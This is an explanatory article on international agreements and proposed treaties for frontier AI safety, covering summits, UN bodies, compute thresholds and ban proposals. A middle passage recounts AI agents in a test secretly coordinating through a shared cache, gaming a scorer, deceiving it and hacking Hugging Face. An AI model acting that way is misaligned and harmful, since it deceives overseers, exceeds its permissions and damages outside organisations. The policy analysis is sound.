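# International agreements on frontier AI safety and the duties of states

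## What has been agreed so far, and what kinds of agreement there are

In international agreements on frontier AI safety, governments, often joined by companies, set out what they will do about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One danger is misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Governments have issued such agreements since 2023, and nearly all are political declarations, which do not legally bind the states that endorse them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model a company may build.

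Governments, UN officials, researchers and campaigners disagree about what should come next. Some want a treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Some would accept an international agency, or common testing standards not backed by a treaty. The United States government opposes global rules. There is also a more basic disagreement about what states already owe one another under laws written without AI in mind.

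### Why frontier AI is an international matter

Very few countries build frontier models. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in Geneva that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). Those decisions affect people far beyond the countries where they are made. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as a reason for backing a joint appeal by some twenty governments in September 2026. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

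That appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cited AI systems that had recently got round test safeguards and into real-world systems. One such case has an unusually full public record. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a given flaw and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers six days of access, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

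Some exercises were impossible by mistake, because the flaw in question could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from a shared store and found that they could leave messages by creating folders in its cache. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any exercise, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. (As METR understands it, the scorer made no such check.) They therefore tried to deceive the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how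 the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

The figures are estimates. METR used AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts, and its data was missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

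OpenAI stated that the model mainly behind the attack was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. This matters because many agreements attach their duties to a model's release. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented this break-in, which happened during a test. The case is only indirect evidence of harm between states, since both companies have headquarters in the United States. But agents that can reach one company over the internet can reach others, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times. In November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

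### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Making one takes several steps, and a state can stop at any of them. Negotiators settle the text, and a minister or head of government signs it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet commit the state to the terms, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to join. The state accepts the terms as binding by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote at home (in the United States, by two thirds of the Senate). The treaty takes effect only when it enters into force, typically once a set number of states have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that have ratified it.

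A treaty can take decades to enter into force. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and agreed that it would take effect only after 44 named countries had ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force.

A framework convention is also a treaty and goes through the same steps, but its parties write down goals, general duties and a schedule of meetings, and leave the figures to later agreements, often called protocols. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states agreed to report their emissions and to keep meeting. The first binding numerical targets came five years later, in Kyoto. A state that joins a framework convention therefore accepts few obligations at first, but it also joins a process that may lead to more.

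A state that endorses a political declaration takes on no legal duty to the other signatories. No parliament has to approve the text, no court can hear a complaint about a breach, and the next government can drop it without notice. Governments can even publish different versions of the same declaration, as France and Canada did on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France had organised. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification, meaning checks that other parties are keeping an agreement, among its urgent priorities. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same list without the word. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, acknowledged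 that such statements signal a government's approach, but argued that they fail without regulators to follow them up.

Company commitments are promises by firms, usually made to a government or alongside a declaration by governments, and they impose no duty on any state. In September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

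The last kind of agreement is a bilateral channel, in which two governments arrange to talk through regular meetings of officials or an emergency line. It obliges them only to take part, unless they agree in writing to do more. Senior US and Chinese officials pledged on 20 September 2026 to hold further talks on AI safety.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

Most of the declarations come from a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. According to the UK government's summary at the time, they agreed that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems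 in controlling it. They undertook to work together on the science of those risks.

The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed agreements among a slightly different group. Leaders backed a network of public bodies working on AI safety science in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement on severe risks. They named the risk of a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, among others, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States signed this statement, but China is not listed as a signatory. Companies also made commitments in Seoul. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul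 Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* that firms would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model.

The February 2025 summit in Paris took up a broader subject, and the group of signatories changed again. Its declaration dealt with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, and also covered energy use and market concentration. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation", and the British government cited the national interest. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 signatory countries, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports 61.

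The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration, mainly about sharing AI's benefits, that both the United States and China endorsed. The number of signatories has more than tripled since the Bletchley Park summit, but the summits' main subject has moved from severe risks to access and development. Support for the New Delhi text is therefore weak evidence of support for limits on frontier models.

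### The two UN bodies

United Nations members have worked on a separate track. In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by Guterres recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular global dialogue, a fund, a standards exchange and a small UN office, according to his statement in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*. That month, member states decided to create the panel and the dialogue by adopting the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future.

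States took almost another year to agree on terms. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees. Their task is to synthesise existing research in an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. The Assembly required the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe the evidence about a risk to governments but may not recommend a response. The Assembly did not give the Panel power to test models or demand information from companies.

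According to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the Assembly approved the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the Panel then elected the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. Despite the Panel's narrow mandate, its first preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, listed superintelligence that could become hard to control among the risks, as dpa-AFX (2026) reported. A brief on loss of human control followed in September.

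The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies and others compare approaches. It cannot adopt rules, but its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. After the second meeting, in New York in 2027, they are to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

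The Dialogue does offer broad participation. According to Guterres in the Berliner Zeitung, 111 of the countries at the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, had never taken part in an AI debate before.

### Thresholds

Proposals for stronger agreements often attach duties to a threshold beyond which a model or a training run comes under the rules. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, or a size of chip cluster. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance with the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, where N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes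 to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, just under that threshold. The number of operations is easy to define but measures danger only indirectly, and as training methods improve, developers can get more ability out of the same number. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, as shown by tests; the weapons risk that ministers named in Seoul could serve as one. This measures danger more directly, but someone has to build the model before anyone can test it, and a weak test can miss an ability the model has.

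### The texts of 2026

Governments signed several new texts in 2026, and counts of signatories differ by date and method. The 22 leaders who signed the Call for Control on 21 September came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

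The Paris Call began with six states, and its list has since grown. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government, in a message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the first companies to sign, although their own government was not on the list. In the newest text, from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, the summit's hosts appeal for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks.

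| Text | Date | Who had joined, and when | Legally binding? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 92 countries as of March 2026, by the South Centre's count | No | Both joined |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September | No | Neither joined |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups on 9 November; 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November, according to Macron | No | Neither was on the list of 9 November |
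| Bridgetown call for a risk management framework | 23 November 2026 | Issued by the hosts, the UN and Barbados; no list of state signatories at its launch | No | No sign of a commitment from either, the Berliner Zeitung reported |

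## The case for banning superintelligence by treaty

For people who want a treaty to ban superintelligence, the one thing an agreement has to do is stop anyone from building a more capable model. None of the texts that governments signed in 2026 does this. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban in June 2026 in the online magazine Persuasion. Some headlines wrongly credit the article to Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist associated with the magazine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Miotti argued for a ban again in September, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

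### From the premises to a ban

Miotti starts by noting that engineers train AI models on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line like ordinary software, and that even the developers cannot tell why a model does what it does. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model. Capabilities are growing much faster than that understanding, and Miotti sees no near-term prospect of a method that would keep humans in control of systems far more capable than they are.

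*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports this premise with evidence from current models. Developers have tried and failed to stop their models from lying to users, gaming tests and giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests. Controlling a superintelligence looks much harder, and people might not get a second try. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet. Expert opinion is also divided. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while most thought it less likely. Scher and colleagues reply that governments accept nothing close to a 10%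 risk of catastrophe in other fields, such as nuclear power.

The next premise is that a failure to control a superintelligence anywhere would harm everyone. Nuclear weapons stay under their owners' control, but Miotti expects a superintelligence to pursue its own objectives and to be able to overpower the security forces of any state, including the one that built it. Even if a scientist at one company found a way to control such a system, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without using that method, so campaigners want a treaty as well as national laws. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

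Miotti concludes that no state may build superintelligence or let anyone on its territory build it. He rejects the "pacing" of AI development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September, because he argues that reaching superintelligence more slowly would not make it less dangerous. His premises don't support this, since researchers could use the extra time to look for a way to control it. Scher and colleagues, who also want a ban, think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be long enough.

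Miotti also argues that states could enforce a ban, because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and the largest data centres are visible by satellite. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. States that joined would prevent superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone else who tried to build it. Miotti compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945.

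India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. The world has lived with those failures, but on Miotti's account it could not live with even one superintelligence. A ban would therefore have to work much better than the treaty he compares it to.

### The MIRI draft

Miotti's articles do not specify exactly what states would forbid. The most detailed answer comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In November 2025 they published a full draft agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign it.

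MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that would begin with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and that other states would join later. The nuclear ban treaty, by contrast, has no nuclear-armed members. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the Council would run the system from day to day. Its director could tighten a limit immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

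In this proposal, superintelligence means AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the rules use thresholds for training compute. No party may carry out or permit a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

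A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) for many such models, and no government can recall them. The technical body may grant exceptions to the training limits for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

These limits are low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. The European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times higher, and crossing it triggers duties rather than a ban. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium at the same 10²⁴ threshold two years before MIRI did.

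The agreement would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sales to states outside the agreement would normally be refused.

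Parties to the treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. The rest would be banned, and states could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since better methods would make the limits on training less effective. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers.

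A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against the state responsible, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. This would apply even to states that had not joined the treaty. The acting state would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

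The agreement has no end date. A state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms control treaties, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions, so withdrawal would not free it from the ban. This goes well beyond the usual terms of a treaty.

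### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on chips is meant to put the limit on training out of reach for anyone whom inspectors do not watch. In theory an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. In practice about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, is useful work. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and a run of 10²⁴ takes

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

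Scher and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that the chips use a faster 8-bit format at half its top speed, which cuts the time to two years.

| Operations | What the draft requires above this number | 16 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ each | 16 chips on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Report and approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
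| 10²⁴ | No training of new models | 5 years | 2 years |

A small unmonitored cluster is thus poorly suited to training a large new model in secret, but its owner could still exceed the two lower limits, passing the reporting threshold in under three weeks and the limit for older models in six months or less. The second is more worrying because the owner could start from a published model much stronger than anything 16 chips could produce from scratch.

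Combining clusters at full efficiency shortens these times in proportion to the number of clusters. Ten would reach 10²⁴ in six months, and a hundred in 18 days. So the draft forbids owners from linking small clusters, and restricts research that would make it easier to train models across distant sites.

The five-year figure also holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year. After five years, they would have fallen by a factor of 243, and sixteen chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about a week. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year in *The Closing Window* (2026). At the top of that range, one year of progress would cut five years to one month. The limits on computing power would therefore not work for long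 without effective restrictions on research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

Barnett also describes a problem that training limits cannot solve. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips are enough to run it, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If someone trains a model that can do AI research by itself, governments will have to monitor what even small clusters are running. MIRI's draft lets existing models run because, in August 2025, it was not obvious to MIRI that those models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement is now harder to defend. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

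### Two other versions of the ban

*A Narrow Path*, published by ControlAI in 2024, proposes a plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international bodies strong enough to keep those controls in place despite rivalry between states. Scientists would develop powerful AI that remains under human control only after the first two phases.

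MIRI would stop all frontier development in the meantime, whereas *A Narrow Path* would send it through a single international organisation. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, explains this plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025). He endorses the plan but thinks it would need even more political will than his own proposal to limit computing power.

ControlAI has also drafted rules for national regulators in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about a hundred H100s at full speed. MIRI's threshold is sixteen H100s. Regardless of a model's size, regulators would forbid superintelligence, systems without a solid argument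 for their safety, systems able to escape their assigned environment, and AI that improves other AI. The last rule would be hard to apply because AI companies already use their models to write much of their code. A regulator would have to either forbid this common practice or allow an exception so broad that the rule would have little effect.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page counts more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and people as far apart politically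 as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the text and 5% support for the status quo.

Such a wide range of people could sign the sentence partly because it leaves out the difficult details. It does not mention a treaty, and nobody has said who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. A signature is therefore evidence of support for the principle, but not for foreign inspectors in data centres or a ban on publishing research.

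The two texts also differ on how a ban would end. Under the Statement, superintelligence would stay banned as long as the public did not want it, even if scientists considered it safe. MIRI's draft gives the public no such role. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a multi-year record of solving control problems and strong protection against misuse. But the draft's articles leave the decision to the Executive Council, so the United States and China could lift the ban whenever both wanted to, and either country alone could keep it in force.

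Campaigners have also turned to national law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in Britain and the United States. Miotti writes that the British bill, introduced by the MP Alex Sobel on 8 September, would also require the government to promote an international ban. That month, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to adopt licensing and legal liability for AI companies, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. A country can introduce all of these measures without a treaty, but by Miotti's argument they would not protect anyone from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

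### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that lawmakers can define what they want to ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing regulation in the United States, warned that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may soon be out of date. Such rules also miss abilities that a model gains from the software around it and from extra computing power when it runs. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold, but they think a test after training might come too late. They propose letting the technical body revise the thresholds quickly.

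That deals with outdated numbers but not with the breadth of the ban. Miotti promises a narrow ban that would stop superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. MIRI's draft suggests that a ban cannot be both narrow and safe by its supporters' standards. Because nobody knows when training becomes dangerous, the draft sets the limit well below anything MIRI fears, so it also covers ordinary general-purpose models.

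The loss of benefits is a serious objection to a ban. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that AI which could help someone design a deadly virus could also help scientists develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. A ban might deprive people of their best tools against pandemics, climate change or an asteroid. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up useful capabilities, but point out that people could keep using existing models and that research on specific applications, such as drugs and materials, could continue. How much these uses would make up for the loss depends on whether specialised systems can replace better general ones, which neither side demonstrates. The two sides disagree more deeply about the danger itself. The Persuasion article calls the extinction scenario unrealistic, and readers who agree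 will think almost any benefit too much to give up, whereas those who accept MIRI's 10% will find even a large loss acceptable.

Enforcement could also start the kind of conflict that arms control is supposed to prevent. The parties to MIRI's agreement promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action, but a state outside the agreement is not bound by that promise and may have nuclear weapons. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies to armed attacks, and a training run is not obviously an armed attack.

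The draft's voting rules add to the risk. A single party may strike if it decides that it has credible evidence. The Council reviews the strike afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site) on its own territory. The two strongest members would therefore face few formal limits on their use of force.

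Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions. They argue that governments that understood the threat would act against it with or without a treaty, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. MIRI adds that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain most outsiders without their consent. The draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for forceful action. Those cases show that states will attack facilities they consider dangerous enough. They are also the kind of conflict critics have in mind. In both, the attackers were far stronger than the country they bombed, so the cases offer little guidance on what would happen if the suspected data centre were in the United States or China.

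## The case for an international agency and limits that apply at set thresholds

A ban would stop frontier development as soon as it took effect. Many people who worry about the same dangers would instead let companies keep building for now and have states agree in advance on warning signs, such as an alarming test result, that would trigger stricter duties. This approach gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a ban and initially requires less of the United States and China. But it works only if somebody notices the warning sign in time and has the authority to act on it.

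### What the Call for Control asks, and of whom

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the closest a large group of governments has come to this position. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatures, including their own. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it. Hindustan Times noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing at the launch.

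In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders address companies, governments and UN members separately. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd because the leaders are asking the companies themselves, and do not ask any government to require the tests by law.

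Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They could start all of this without creating a new institution.

The Call's request to UN members has the most ambitious subject but the weakest wording. It asks them to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A government can explore the idea and then drop it. Enabling verification could mean only approving methods for others to use, and convening states leaves every decision to them. The Call does not propose giving the institution power to enter a data centre or stop a training run.

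Both initiators went further than the Call in their own statements. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb urges UN members to act to create such bodies, and Støre insists that the most advanced models be developed only at a pace that lets people keep control. The Straits Times pointed out that the Call itself does not openly ask for a slowdown. Its softer wording may have allowed leaders with very different interests in AI, from Kenya to the United Arab Emirates, to sign it.

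Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, and its record is mixed. Its inspectors can measure uranium, whereas an AI agency would have to interpret test results, which experts can dispute in good faith. The IAEA's history offers some support for starting small. States approved its statute in 1956 and gave it a larger mandate twelve years later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though few supporters of an AI agency think they have that much time.

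### Models for an agency

The comparison with the IAEA is older than the Call. Guterres backed an AI agency of that kind in 2023, according to Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, separates four jobs that politicians tend to give to a single agency.

A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, if governments did not politicise its work. The UN's scientific panel now does something similar. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models, which is closest to what Stubb and Støre want. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to societies that lack access. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical safety methods, though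 it would need access to models that companies own. Ho and colleagues call it "more speculative" that any of these bodies could ease the rivalry between states that makes AI more dangerous. An agency would need the great powers to cooperate, so it cannot be counted on to bring about that cooperation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other designs that researchers have since proposed. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify states rather than models. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so staying outside would be costly. Others would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a certain size.

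### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten reject an exemption for such a laboratory. Their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. They think it could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

A threshold for training compute would serve as a first filter. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a range that spans a factor of ten thousand. Sixteen H100 chips, each running at a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the lower figure in under two days and the higher one in about 50 years.

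Above the threshold, institute staff would test the model at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, set a goal of less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

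If the institutes find that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, member states must make sure that its development pauses. But the treaty has two standards of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is not too dangerous, while a pause is required only if they determine that it is. Many results will fall in between. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, notes that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. An unclear result stops development if the developer has to prove safety, but not if the institute has to prove danger.

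National institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in their own country. Other states would then have to accept the American institute's verdict on American models and a Chinese body's verdict on Chinese ones.

The treaty has no rule for ending a pause, though presumably a pause ends once the institutes are satisfied. A framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues is a little more explicit, forbidding development above an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Neither covers the case where the developer needs to train the model further, which is itself development, to make it safer.

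### Red lines and pacing

Some campaigners want governments to start by agreeing on what AI must never do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks them for clear and verifiable prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). They left governments to choose the prohibitions. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* lists bioweapon design, mass surveillance and the impersonation of people among the suggested bans. A state can forbid impersonation without knowing how capable a model is, but a ban on models that can design a bioweapon depends on a capability test. As of early December 2026, states had not reached the agreement.

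In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), says the warning signs have already appeared and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed misbehaviour that could have been catastrophic in more capable models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that today's models are worth studying and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

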